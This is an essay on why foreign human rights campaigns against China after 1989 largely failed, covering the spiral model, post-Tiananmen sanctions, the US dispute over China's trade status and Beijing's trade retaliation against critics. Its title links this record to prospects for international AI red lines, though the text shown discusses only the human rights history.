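# Why transnational human rights campaigns against China have largely failed, and what this predicts for AI red lines

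## How foreign campaigns are meant to change a government's conduct

Since the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, people outside China have tried to change how the Chinese government treats its citizens. They include exiled dissidents, organisations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, Western governments and parliaments, and United Nations officials. They have used economic sanctions, public condemnation, votes at the UN and import bans. Some prisoners went free, Beijing signed treaties, and the legislature rewrote some laws. But the campaigners rarely made progress on policies that the Communist Party thought essential to its rule. Their record matters to other campaigners who now want governments, including China's, to agree on AI red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI systems that an international agreement would prohibit outright.

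Political scientists worked out in the 1990s how foreign human rights campaigns can succeed, mostly by studying countries other than China. Their account breaks a campaign into steps, any of which can fail.

### The boomerang pattern

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied transnational advocacy networks, in which activists, organisations, officials and experts in several countries work together for a shared cause. They wanted to explain why a government that ignores its own citizens sometimes gives way to foreigners who take up those citizens' cause, and they called their explanation the boomerang pattern.

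A campaign starts with a group inside the country, such as the relatives of political prisoners. The courts turn them away and the newspapers will not print their story, so they send names, dates and testimony abroad. Foreign organisations check the material, publish it and take it to politicians and diplomats. A foreign government or an international body then presses the offending government. If the pressure is strong enough, that government changes how it treats the people who first complained.

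One of Keck and Sikkink's main cases was Argentina under the military junta that took power in 1976. Families of people abducted by the security forces passed their evidence to foreign human rights groups, Washington cut military aid, and in 1979 the junta let in investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The campaign worked because the families could still talk to foreigners, the foreigners had allies in the US government, and the junta wanted what Washington was withholding. A government that understands this pattern can try to break any of these links, for instance by closing the domestic groups that supply the information.

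Outside pressure needs leverage, and Keck and Sikkink distinguished two kinds. Material leverage ties the complaint to something the government wants, such as trade, loans, arms, aid or sometimes votes in an international organisation. It works on a government that depends on those pressing it, but much less well on one whose critics also want access to its market. Moral leverage exposes a government's conduct to an audience whose opinion the government values, and it works best when the government has already publicly promised to behave otherwise.

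Moral leverage depends on more assumptions than its users tend to admit. Human Rights Watch's Asia division once described its goal as making abusive governments "pay a heavy price in reputation and legitimacy". Wachman (2001), in *Does the diplomacy of shame promote human rights in China?*, identified two premises in that mission statement: that citizens of the target state will hear the criticism and press for reform, and that a government under scrutiny will take steps to improve. Neither premise is safe to assume in a country with a controlled press and no legal opposition. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, add that shaming can succeed only if the target, or some audience that matters to the outcome, already believes the norm is valid.

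### The spiral model

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink stretched the boomerang into a longer sequence in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). In their spiral model campaigners throw the boomerang again and again, and the government's position shifts as they do. They drew the model from eleven countries, among them Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Poland and South Africa, but not China. It has five phases:

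1. Repression. The domestic opposition is too weak to challenge the government. A network forms abroad only if news of the abuses gets out.
2. Denial. Campaigners lobby foreign governments and international organisations. The accused government rejects the charge and also the right of outsiders to make it, usually by appeal to sovereignty.
3. Tactical concessions. If the pressure continues, the government takes limited, often reversible steps, such as freeing a known prisoner, to win back aid or escape isolation.
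4. Prescriptive status. The government begins to cite the norms when it describes its own behaviour and that of others, and it accepts them formally, whatever its leaders privately believe.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour. Compliance becomes habit, and domestic courts enforce it. Violations still happen, but as breaches of a rule that the government accepts.

The most important step in the model is from concessions to formal acceptance, when a government that only wanted to placate foreigners ends up bound. Risse and Sikkink saw two ways this could happen. A small opening may embolden domestic critics, so that the government faces more pressure than before it made the concession. Or officials may give assurances they do not intend to honour, and critics quote them back until evasion becomes embarrassing. Rein Müllerson, a scholar of international law, called this the "hypocrisy trap". Wachman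 applied the idea to China, whose leaders had by then signed nine of 25 major human rights conventions and so exposed themselves to demands that they keep their word.

Foreigners can point to a broken promise, but Risse and Sikkink held that a government changes its conduct only when it also faces pressure at home. Where domestic opposition was weak, they found that the network's hardest task was getting the government to make even concessions. They also described how the process stalls when foreign governments, which seldom keep up one human rights policy for long, put trade or strategy first again and the pressure eases. In Indonesia and Guatemala, elites weakened the pressure by appealing to nationalism.

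Risse and Börzel report that when an authoritarian country's human rights record improved in the model's original cases, it did so through regime change and democratisation, except in Morocco. Foreign pressure may have helped bring down the old governments, or they may have fallen for other reasons. Either way, these cases offer little evidence about how outside pressure affects an authoritarian government that stays in power, as China's has.

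Risse, Ropp and Sikkink published a revision, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, in 2013. Statistical studies had by then shown that governments which ratify human rights treaties do not for that reason obey them. Risse and Börzel, who summarised the new work, therefore separate commitment from compliance. Commitment means that a government accepts a norm as binding, usually by signing or ratifying a treaty. Compliance means sustained behaviour that conforms to it. Four mechanisms can carry a government from one to the other:

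- coercion, through force or legal enforcement;
- incentives, meaning sanctions and rewards;
- persuasion, together with shaming and the wider force of public argument;
- capacity-building, for states that are willing to comply but unable.

Risse and Börzel rate incentives above coercion and regard pure persuasion as extremely rare between states. They also point out a weakness of incentives, which don't change the target's interests. A government that changes its conduct in return for a trade benefit may change back when the benefit ends.

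The revision also set out conditions under which these mechanisms should work. Democracies comply more readily than autocracies. A state has to control its own territory and officials. Compliance is easier when those who make the promise also carry it out. For example, a central government can usually stop its army from torturing people more easily than it can stop every local police station. The last two conditions restate the older idea of leverage. A target is materially vulnerable if it lacks economic and military resources, and socially vulnerable if it wants good standing in a community that cares about human rights.

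China does badly on most of this list. It is an autocracy with a strong central state, so the central government, at least, lacks the will to comply rather than the capacity. It is also rich and well armed, and Risse and Börzel doubt that sanctions alone, even from the whole international community, could move Beijing from commitment to compliance. They suspect that shaming works poorly on autocracies, where no domestic institutions embody the norm, and that sanctions and rewards may work better. But they also expect sanctions to work poorly on materially powerful states, so a powerful autocracy escapes much of the pressure from both shaming and sanctions. Campaigns can still appeal to its wish for standing abroad, but a state with enough friends can build a rival argument, as several Asian governments did in the 1990s when they set "Asian values" against Western accounts of human rights.

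### Where scholars placed China on the spiral

Wachman looked for signs of shame among China's leaders and found indignation instead. Under his demanding test, crediting shaming with an improvement required showing that the leaders could feel shame, that critics had aroused it, that the leaders then acted, and that their action improved the protection of rights. His evidence came largely from government white papers and from the behaviour of leaders abroad. In the white papers, the government defended its record, put subsistence and development before civil liberties, and accused Western states of using human rights as a political lever. Premier Zhu Rongji, who met protests throughout his 1999 North American tour, complained that his mouth had blistered from talking about human rights at every stop, which Wachman read as exasperation.

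Wachman also looked at when China released prisoners. It freed Wei Jingsheng, its best-known political prisoner, in 1993, just as the International Olympic Committee was choosing a host for the 2000 Games. Beijing lost the vote, and the authorities later arrested Wei again. Other releases came shortly before American decisions on China's trade status. Wachman concluded that the process had "stalled" at tactical concessions, and he feared that foreign shaming might strengthen opponents of reform by giving them a nationalist argument.

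The timing is good evidence that the releases were bargaining moves. The white papers are weaker evidence of what leaders felt, since a government that was privately stung might still publish a defiant response. Wachman raises the backlash inside the leadership as a possibility but offers little evidence for it. He also includes the view of Andrew Nathan, a specialist on Chinese politics, who thought that foreign pressure had worked in China to some extent because it pushed in the same direction as domestic forces.

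Fleay (2006), in *Human rights, transnational actors and the Chinese government*, studied a much longer period, from the "anti-rightist" campaign of 1957–58, in which the Party punished its critics on a vast scale, to the end of 2003. She found that the spiral model explained many of the changes in the government's practices and in its responses to critics. By the end of the period, many of its responses fitted phase three. She used interviews with Amnesty International officials, the annual reports of human rights organisations and the texts of new laws. Such evidence can be ambiguous. In the criminal law of 1997, for example, legislators replaced the notorious category of "counter-revolutionary crimes" with "crimes endangering state security", which they did not define.

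Fleay's more important finding was that the model leaves out a state's influence on international norms and on the network that promotes them. Risse and his colleagues traced only the norms' influence on the state, so their model cannot explain how Beijing came to have such a hold over the machinery that is supposed to enforce those norms.

Katrin Kinzelbach examined China for the 2013 revision in *Resisting the power of human rights*. She called it a "particularly hard case", with both kinds of vulnerability in decline. China's rise was reducing its material exposure, and after the 2008 financial crisis its leaders rebuked foreign critics with growing confidence instead of trying to show that they complied. She opened with the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, awarded to the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo. Beijing kept him in prison, put his wife under house arrest and threatened diplomatic and economic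 consequences to keep foreign diplomats away from the ceremony. One episode proves little about a trend, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's own promises were gradually drawing it into compliance.

These scholars disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wachman asked whether shaming had produced lasting protection and measured China against a society that respects rights. Fleay asked whether Beijing's responses came in the order the model predicts, and she started from the Mao era, compared with which almost any later year looks like progress. Kinzelbach applied the revised conditions to a far stronger China. A government can stay in phase three for decades, so Fleay can be right that China reached that phase even if Wachman is right that shaming did not produce lasting protection.

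Because the model allows a country to stall at any point for any length of time, few observations could count against it. China also fit several phases at once. In the 1990s Beijing denounced foreign criticism as interference (phase two), freed prisoners to gain an advantage (phase three), and signed treaties (phase four).

### Four levels of success

The phases describe a whole government's path and are awkward for judging a single campaign. A simpler scale measures what the campaign changed.

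| Level | What counts | Example from China |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The government changes what it says: it adopts the vocabulary of human rights, or answers criticism that it used to ignore | The white paper on human rights of November 1991 |
| Tactical concessions | The government takes a limited, often reversible step to relieve pressure | The release of Wei Jingsheng in 1993 |
| Law | The government signs or ratifies a treaty, or changes a statute | The signature of the UN covenant on civil and political rights in October 1998 |
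| Practice | Officials treat people differently as a rule and for years, including people whom nobody abroad has heard of | It would count if police across the country stopped jailing peaceful critics |

Change need not move through the levels in order. A legislature can pass a law that the police ignore, and an abuse can become rarer without any change in the law. Change within a level can also be partial. Ratifying a treaty binds a state in a way that signing it does not, and China had still not ratified the covenant when Kinzelbach (2013) reviewed its record in a German-language article.

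The scale excludes sanctions, UN resolutions and import bans because they are means of pressure and do not show whether anything changed in China. A change at any level does not by itself show that foreigners caused it. A concession may also save a life but be poor evidence about the system. Wachman observed that a government disregards its courts when it frees a prisoner for political reasons, just as it does when it jails him for political reasons.

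### What the UN's human rights bodies can and cannot do

Much of the campaigning ran through four UN institutions, none of which can compel a government to act. The Commission on Human Rights, made up of elected member states, could adopt a resolution condemning a country or appoint an investigator, but its members could also block a vote on a draft resolution by passing a no-action motion. The Human Rights Council, with 47 elected members in Geneva, replaced it in 2006. The Council can condemn, set up inquiries and review every state's record in turn, but it cannot enter a country without permission or impose penalties. Every UN member has a seat on the Third Committee, the General Assembly's committee for human rights. Its votes therefore show how all UN members divide, though its resolutions are only recommendations. At both the Council and the Third Committee, governments may instead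 read out a joint statement, which needs no vote and is not binding. OHCHR, the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is a secretariat, so it can gather evidence and publish findings without a vote, but it too needs a government's consent to visit. Only the Security Council can order binding sanctions, and China has a veto there.

These bodies mainly offer campaigners moral leverage. Dukalskis (2022) notes that international organisations help to codify norms and that their approval can make human rights more legitimate to the public. A government that wants different norms can use the same powers, and he studies China's work in the Human Rights Council as an example. Some scholars think the Council protects rights poorly anyway. *China's Challenge to International Human Rights* (2019) quotes a 2011 assessment that it was failing to fulfil its mandate, especially in protecting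 rights, though that assessment covered the Council's first few years.

### Three campaigns, 1989 to the present

The Tiananmen campaign began after the killings of 4 June 1989. Kinzelbach recounts in *China's White Paper on Human Rights* that the United States and the members of what is now the European Union imposed sanctions, and that a UN sub-commission adopted a critical resolution on 31 August. Beijing published its white paper on human rights in November 1991. In the United States, the campaign turned into a yearly dispute over China's trade status that lasted until Congress approved permanent normal status in 2000.

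Between 1990 and 2004, Western governments repeatedly proposed resolutions on China at the UN Commission on Human Rights. None passed, which Kinzelbach attributes to Beijing's pressure on other members. The Human Rights Council replaced the Commission in 2006.

The Xinjiang campaign responded to the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims that began in China's far north-west in 2017. From 2019, groups of states read rival joint statements at the UN. In December 2021, the US Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bars most goods from the region. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published its assessment of Xinjiang in August 2022, and that October the Human Rights Council voted against holding a debate on it.

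## Sanctions after Tiananmen and the dispute over China's trade status

On 5 June 1989, the day after the killings, President George H. W. Bush suspended American arms sales to China and visits between the two countries' military leaders. On 20 June he also stopped high-level government exchanges and told American representatives at the international development banks to seek a delay in new loans. A week later in Madrid, the leaders of the twelve European Community countries declared an embargo on arms trade with China (European Council, 1989). They also suspended ministerial contacts, put off new cooperation projects and called for a delay in World Bank credits. Japan froze a promised package of cheap loans, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) valued at 810 billion yen, or $5.6 billion.

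The World Bank acted before most governments. Its president, Barber Conable, held back a first loan on 8 June, and by the end of the month the bank had deferred $780 million in loans, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Bank Defers Loans to China* (1989). The US Congress added its own penalties over the winter. The American dates in this table come from two studies by Congress's research staff, Dumbaugh's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (1998) and the Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997).

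| Measure | Start | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on arms sales and military exchanges | 5 June 1989 | First exception on 7 July 1989; the arms ban remains |
| US ban on high-level visits | 20 June 1989 | Bush's envoys broke it in July and December 1989; it ended on 30 November 1990 |
| Freeze on World Bank loans | 8 June 1989 | Loans for "basic human needs" resumed in February 1990; total lending passed its old level within two years |
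| European arms embargo | 27 June 1989 | Remains |
| European suspension of ministerial contacts and new projects | 27 June 1989 | Governments began restoring both in October 1990 |
| Japanese freeze on loans | After June 1989 | Ended in November 1990 |
| US ban on export credits | 19 December 1989 | Bush waived it the same day |
| US bans on satellite exports, police equipment, investment insurance and nuclear cooperation | 16 February 1990 | Presidents waived the satellite ban case by case; the nuclear ban ended in January 1998; the others were still in force that year |

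The arms embargoes have lasted longest. The EU's official Sanctions Map still lists the Madrid embargo in 2026, with no expiry date. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *EU arms embargo on China* notes that the embargo rests on a political declaration and that Britain and France have interpreted it in their own ways. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016) found relatively few American restrictions on trade by that year, though Washington still limited its aid to China and its support for Chinese loan requests at the international banks.

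### Why the front broke

None of these governments had restricted ordinary trade. European Community leaders left trade with China alone, the Los Angeles Times reported in *West Europe Follows U.S. Lead, Suspends Normal China Ties*, which put its value at just under $15 billion in the year before the killings. Three days before the killings, Bush had recommended another year of normal tariffs for China, and no member of Congress introduced a resolution against it that year.

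Bush also began to undo his own sanctions almost at once. In early July 1989, weeks after banning high-level visits, he secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and the deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, to Beijing. Chinese leaders deciding whether to wait out the sanctions therefore knew within about five weeks of the crackdown that the president wanted to repair relations. The two men went again on 9 December, and the public learned of the July trip only on 18 December. By then the State Department had also let Boeing sell China four airliners whose navigation systems had possible military uses. On 19 December Bush waived the new ban on export credits and approved licences for American satellites to launch on Chinese rockets.

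The allies had followed Washington without much conviction. In June 1989 an official at HM Treasury (1989), Britain's finance ministry, advised backing the American request to delay World Bank loans, mainly to "stay in line with the rest of G7", the group of large industrial democracies. The official worried about the precedent, since Britain had voted for loans to Chile and Argentina on the principle that the bank should ignore politics. A government that joins sanctions to stay in line with its allies has little reason to keep them once the leading country relaxes its own.

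In January 1990 Washington agreed to support World Bank loans to China for basic human needs, and in May that category was stretched to include $300 million for planting trees. World Bank lending to China fell from $1.3 billion to $590 million in the year to June 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*. The World Bank puts the following year's figure at $1.58 billion. Many commercial banks followed the World Bank's lead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Bank to Consider New Loans to China*, so its renewed lending also made private credit easier to get.

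Japan had the most money at stake, since its banks had lent China more than any other country's and its government was by far the largest donor. At their Houston summit in July 1990, the G7 leaders agreed to explore loans beyond basic needs. Japan ended its freeze in November and soon released $902 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Extend $975-Million Loan* (1991). Bush received the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, in Washington on 30 November. Press reports described the invitation as thanks for China's decision not to vote against UN resolutions on Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait that August.

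By May 1990 the Chinese government had lifted martial law in Beijing and Lhasa, resumed scholarly exchanges with the United States and freed nearly 800 people detained after the protests. But *Events of 1990*, a human rights survey of that year, describes mounting arrests and trials of democracy activists, at least one new execution, and thousands of people still detained without charge. Foreign governments thus resumed lending after these tactical concessions, while the repression that had prompted the sanctions continued.

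### How trade status became a yearly vote

As the president eased the sanctions, American critics of China looked for a form of pressure he could not waive on his own, and settled on China's most-favoured-nation (MFN) status. Despite its name, MFN status means only normal tariff treatment. Dumbaugh puts the average American tariff on Chinese goods at about 7.5 per cent with MFN status and about 45 per cent without it.

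China's MFN status came up for renewal every year because of the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. Congress had aimed the amendment at the Soviet Union, which stopped many of its citizens from leaving. It denies MFN status to a "nonmarket economy" that restricts emigration, but the president may waive the rule for a year at a time, and presidents had done so for China since 1980. Each waiver ran until 3 July. The president had to recommend extending it by 3 June, and Congress could reject the extension by joint resolution up to 60 days after 3 July. If Congress did nothing, the waiver continued.

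Few people in Washington worried about Chinese emigration, but the procedure appealed to critics because it forced a debate on China every summer, close to the anniversary of the killings. However, a president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of renewal needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

From 1990 to 1992, some critics tried to end China's MFN status at once, while a larger group preferred to renew it and set conditions for the following year's renewal. In October 1990 the House of Representatives voted 247–174 for immediate revocation and 384–30 for conditions that included freeing political prisoners and ending religious persecution. The Senate adjourned without acting on either.

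In 1991 Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat from San Francisco, sponsored the main bill to put conditions on China's trade status. It added demands about weapons sales, Tibet and forced abortion, and it passed the House 313–112. The Senate passed its version only 55–44. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the text, and Bush vetoed it on 2 March 1992. The House voted to override him, but the Senate's 60–38 vote fell short of two-thirds.

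Supporters tried again that summer with a narrower bill. If China failed to meet its conditions, only goods from state-owned enterprises would lose normal tariff rates. That would spare private exporters on the southern coast, whom opponents of the earlier bill had described as the most liberal force in the country. Critics doubted that customs officers could tell the two kinds of goods apart. Bush vetoed this bill too, and on 1 October the Senate again fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him, voting 59 to 40.

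No condition became law, but the votes had some effect. To keep enough senators on his side, Bush opened investigations into Chinese trade practices and had customs officials look into exports made by prison labour. By mid-1992 a House committee was crediting China with lower trade barriers, an agreement on intellectual property and a promise not to send certain missiles to the Middle East. Beijing also signed an agreement on prison-labour exports. Some of these issues carried smaller, separate penalties. Washington lifted sanctions on two Chinese companies in March 1992 after Beijing pledged in writing to observe international limits on missile exports. Chinese leaders gave Bush very little on political prisoners, and Dumbaugh notes that in 1991 they passed up chances to strengthen his position by releasing some.

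### Clinton's conditions

Bill Clinton had accused Bush during the 1992 campaign of coddling dictators. On 28 May 1993, four months into his presidency, he renewed China's MFN status for a year and set terms for the renewal after that. The order, which is the White House's *Conditions for Renewal of Most Favored Nation Status* (1993), made two conditions mandatory. Secretary of State Warren Christopher could not recommend renewal in 1994 unless he found that:

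- renewal would substantially promote freedom of emigration, as the Trade Act already required;
- China was complying with the 1992 agreement on prison labour.

On five other subjects he had to decide whether China had made "overall, significant progress":

- taking steps to begin adhering to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights;
- releasing and accounting for people held for the non-violent expression of their beliefs;
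- treating prisoners humanely, for instance by letting international organisations into prisons;
- protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage;
- permitting international radio and television broadcasts into China.

These terms were loose. A government can take steps to begin adhering to a declaration without changing much, and "overall" progress allowed a good result on one subject to offset a bad one on another. The order also restricted what Christopher could recommend, but not what Clinton could decide. Its wording supports the cautious description in Herwig's *The Crisis of Linkage* (2020), a study based on newly available archives, of an order that "seemed to condition" trade on human rights.

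Congress was nevertheless satisfied. Pelosi and the Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, set aside their own bills, and in July the House rejected revocation by 318 to 105. The campaigners had got the president to adopt the policy his predecessor had vetoed twice.

Relations with China then deteriorated quickly. In August Washington imposed sanctions over missile technology that China had sent to Pakistan. In September Beijing lost its bid for the 2000 Olympics and blamed American opposition, and in October it tested a nuclear weapon. Clinton's officials began to fear that he could not renew MFN status on his own terms. According to press reports that Dumbaugh cites, he signed a classified memorandum in mid-September setting a new course that officials called "comprehensive engagement". Several senior American officials travelled to Beijing that autumn, and in November Clinton met President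 Jiang Zemin in Seattle.

### What Beijing conceded

The clearest evidence that Beijing responded to the deadline comes from John Kamm, an American businessman who negotiated over individual prisoners and later founded the organisation Dui Hua. Before visiting Beijing in May 1993, he sent lists of prisoners to four government bodies. During the visit, officials told him that Xu Wenli, a veteran of the Democracy Wall protests of the late 1970s, would go free on 26 May, in anticipation of the MFN decision. Clinton signed his order on 28 May. Of the 20 people Kamm asked about, he knows of nine who received a shorter sentence, parole or early release.

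That count includes three Catholics, but by Kamm's own account two of them had already left prison in 1992, so his visit did not free them. He also thought the official at his most important meeting was worried about the Olympic bid. Trade and the Games both gave China reasons for leniency in 1993, and their effects are hard to separate. The releases were not secure either. Police detained Xu again in 1998, and a court sentenced him for endangering state security.

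China made more concessions before the 1994 deadline. It released more dissidents, resolved the outstanding emigration cases that Washington had raised, and agreed on a procedure for disputes over prison labour. For the first time, it gave the Americans information about Tibetan prisoners. It also explicitly said it adhered to the Universal Declaration and opened talks about its jamming of Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster. On the four-level scale, these were changes in words and tactical concessions. Talks with the Red Cross about access to prisons produced no agreement, and courts kept jailing Tibetans for peaceful protest.

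Christopher went to Beijing in March 1994 to say that China needed to make much faster progress on human rights. Police detained several dissidents, including Wei Jingsheng, shortly before he arrived, and the trip achieved little. That month Qian Qichen said publicly that Clinton had trapped himself by setting a deadline. Newspapers soon reported that the administration planned to drop the link between trade and human rights, and Christopher called Mitchell and Pelosi to deny it.

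On 26 May 1994 Clinton renewed China's MFN status and ended its link to human rights. He accepted Christopher's finding that China had not made overall, significant progress, but said that linkage had "reached the end of the usefulness of that policy", according to the White House's *President Clinton Press Conference on Human Rights in China, 1994* (1994). Christopher had also found that China met both mandatory conditions. That finding was generous on prison labour, since officials conceded to reporters that there was "some evidence" of continuing exports of prison-made goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Rights Still a Central Element, U.S. Officials Say*.

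Clinton kept the remaining Tiananmen sanctions and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition, a trade worth about $100 million a year according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Reverses His Policy, Renews China Trade Status*. In August the House voted 356 to 75 against revoking China's trade status, and 270 to 158 against a Pelosi bill that would have penalised goods from the Chinese army and state companies.

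### Why Clinton gave way

Many critics at the time blamed business. There is plenty of evidence that companies lobbied, much of it in *Profits or Principles?* (Jarrett 1996), an essay for the US National War College. Companies had relied on Bush's vetoes, and the 1993 order alarmed them. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and a special coalition on China trade campaigned for a year. In April 1994 the heads of more than 400 companies in California, a state Clinton needed for re-election, wrote to him in favour of renewal. Chinese delegations with multibillion-dollar shopping lists toured the United States that April and May, giving American companies another reason to speak up. Robert Rubin, who ran Clinton's National Economic Council, denied that business pressure had decided the matter, though he would probably have denied it even if it were true. But companies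 had also opposed conditions in 1993 and lost, so lobbying alone does not explain why they won a year later.

The policy changed partly because different officials were now making the decision. The State Department and the National Security Council had written the 1993 order. By early 1994 the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Agriculture Department, the trade representative and Rubin's National Economic Council had joined the argument. In January Rubin publicly suggested that the government should separate trade from human rights. A month later Winston Lord, the State Department's senior official for Asia, assured Congress that the link remained in place. In mid-March a team from the two councils took over the policy review from Lord. By May, Jarrett writes, the bureaucracy was largely united, and he thinks this may explain why Clinton abandoned linkage completely instead of retreating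 gradually.

Clinton also had strategic reasons to drop the threat. Negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme had reached a critical stage, and China had a veto in the UN Security Council. Lord himself warned Christopher in April of a "malaise" in relations with Asia. No other government supported the threat, and Clinton gave this as one reason for slow progress: "no other nation agreed with us". But China's veto and market had been just as obvious in May 1993, so the only strategic reason that explains the timing is the worsening Korean dispute.

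In *Engaging a State that Resists Sanctions Pressure*, Chi-hung Wei (2015) argues that supporters of trade changed Clinton's mind. In 1993 Clinton had maintained that a humane, democratic China would neither spread weapons nor trade unfairly. Supporters of MFN status kept these goals but persuaded him that open trade would achieve them sooner. Clinton's press conference fits this account, because he predicted that contact and growth would improve human rights, as he thought they had in Taiwan and South Korea. But he could have used the same argument if he had needed to retreat for other reasons, so the press conference doesn't show that the argument persuaded him.

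Jarrett suggests that the threat had worked better under Bush, who opposed it. Bush's diplomats could tell the Chinese that without some concession the president might lose the next veto fight. Clinton could not say this, because he had made the threat himself and would not have vetoed a bill like Pelosi's. The danger to China was therefore formally greater, but Beijing took it less seriously because it had watched Clinton turn to engagement in September, approve the sale of a supercomputer, talk to Jiang about American jobs and send cabinet members on trade missions. The other explanations help account for Beijing's doubts. Lobbying and quarrels between departments made the threat politically harder to carry out, and Chinese officials could see both.

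### When a threat stops being credible

The trade figures for 1993 show that a large threat can fail even when the target has more to lose. Jarrett puts Chinese exports to the United States at $31.5 billion, nearly a third of everything China sold abroad. He cites a World Bank study suggesting that losing MFN status might cut those exports by 96 per cent, or $30.2 billion. American exports to China were $8.8 billion. Even if Beijing had carried out its threat to retaliate and blocked all of them, China would, on the World Bank estimate, have lost more than three times as much trade as the United States.

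Chinese leaders, however, had to weigh that loss by the chance that it would happen. Call the loss *L*, the chance that Washington acts *p*, and the price to Beijing of meeting the conditions *K*. Beijing has a reason to comply only if

*p* × *L* > *K*.

Nobody knows what *K* was. Suppose that Chinese leaders would have given up $5 billion a year in exports to avoid loosening their hold on dissent. They should then comply only if *p* was above 5 ÷ 30.2, or about 17 per cent. The expected loss would be $15.1 billion if they saw an even chance of revocation, which is enough to justify complying, but only about $3 billion if they saw one chance in ten, in which case they should refuse.

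The value of *p* depends on what Washington would want to do after a refusal. By then the threat would have failed, and carrying it out would have meant losing jobs that depended on exports to China, which Clinton put at more than 150,000. American shoppers would also have paid more for goods from elsewhere. Washington would have gained little beyond a reputation for keeping its word. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, pointed out in 1991 that revocation would "dismantle our leverage", because a penalty already in force can no longer serve as a threat. Once Beijing concluded that Clinton valued his reputation on this issue less than the jobs, it had reason to put *p* close to zero, and then even the threat of a $30 billion loss could not persuade it to comply.

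These calculations are rough, because exports are not profits and China would have found other buyers for some of its goods. If those sales had recovered half the loss, the necessary *p* would have doubled to about 33 per cent, which would have made the threat even weaker.

The ban on importing Chinese guns and ammunition cost Americans little, so Clinton could impose it without much trouble. But it covered only about 0.3 per cent of China's exports to the United States, too little to put much pressure on China. Neither Bush nor Clinton tried imposing tariffs only on goods from state-owned companies, which might have hurt China without costing Americans too much, if customs officers could have enforced them.

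### The case that linkage was working

Clinton called linkage "constructive" on the day he ended it, and he could point to the emigration cases, the information about Tibetan prisoners and the dissidents who had gone free. Xu Wenli's release shows that Chinese officials had the MFN calendar in mind. On this view, the policy produced concessions whenever Beijing was uncertain about the outcome, and fewer once Washington removed the uncertainty. The administration began retreating less than four months after signing the order, and its economic officials were publicly arguing against the threat well before the deadline. The threat may therefore have failed in 1994 because the administration had undercut it.

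Mitchell warned at the time that each concession to Beijing "encourages its intransigence". Others wanted Clinton to keep the link between trade status and human rights, and to impose tariffs on part of China's trade because it had missed the conditions. Clinton acknowledged that many of the most vocal human rights advocates favoured such intermediate sanctions over fully revoking China's trade status. A partial penalty in May 1994 would have shown Beijing that missing a deadline had consequences, and it would have left Clinton with further sanctions to threaten the following year.

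This argument is persuasive about prisoners, since linkage helped to free some of them and a firmer administration could probably have freed more. It is weaker on the rest of the order. Even in the months when Beijing was least sure what Clinton would do, it offered nothing that would have limited its power to arrest more critics, and a more credible threat might not have changed that. A firmer policy also needed a president and a Congress willing to accept the consequences every year, and by August 1994 neither was.

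Support for linkage never recovered. The House voted down revocation in 1996, 1997 and 1998, and in 1998 Congress renamed MFN status "normal trade relations", which made it harder to present as a favour to Beijing. In 2000 the House voted 237–197 to make the status permanent, and the Senate agreed. This ended the yearly decision that Beijing had been timing its prisoner releases around.

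## How Beijing makes criticism costly for governments and companies

In the dispute over MFN status, Washington threatened to shut Chinese goods out of the American market. As China's own market grew, Beijing began to threaten its critics with lost trade too, and often carried out the threat.

When a president receives the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, or a company says it will stop buying cotton from Xinjiang, Beijing tends to withhold something that the critic's public will notice and that China can do without or buy elsewhere, such as an aircraft order, a few salmon purchases or a summit. The industry that loses business then typically complains to its own government, much as American companies did over MFN status. Other governments watch and may decide to keep quiet. Retaliation also does China some harm, so Beijing gains most when a few well-publicised cases silence many countries.

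In 2008, when French President Nicolas Sarkozy's office announced that he would meet the Dalai Lama, Chinese officials hinted that trade would suffer, according to Fuchs and Klann (2010), in *Paying a Visit*. Beijing called off a summit with the European Union, whose presidency France then held, and a contract for 150 Airbus planes stalled. Early in 2009 two Chinese trade delegations skipped France, and the first signed deals worth $15 billion elsewhere in Europe. Premier Wen Jiabao said of his European tour that January, "My trip goes around France." Later that year France declared that it recognised Tibet as part of China, and soon afterwards it was again expecting a Chinese trade delegation.

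Poorer neighbours can give way faster. In 2002, after Mongolia's prime minister received the Dalai Lama, China stopped Mongolian imports and blocked the only railway between the two countries. It lifted the ban after a day, but no Mongolian official received the Dalai Lama when he returned in 2006. Politicians further away also became careful. While in opposition in 2007, John Key criticised New Zealand's government for not receiving the Dalai Lama, but he declined to meet him as prime minister in 2009. The Dalai Lama said that most politicians met him before they took office and avoided him afterwards.

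### What a meeting with the Dalai Lama cost

To find out whether such cases were typical, Fuchs and Klann studied exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(exports to China) = *β* × meeting + economic controls + country effect + year effect

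Here "meeting" equals 1 if the country's leader received the Dalai Lama that year or the year before, and 0 otherwise. The country effect controls for fixed traits of a country, such as its distance from China, and the year effect controls for changes that affect all exporters equally. The coefficient *β* therefore measures how a country's exports after a meeting differ from its own exports at other times, after removing the common trend.

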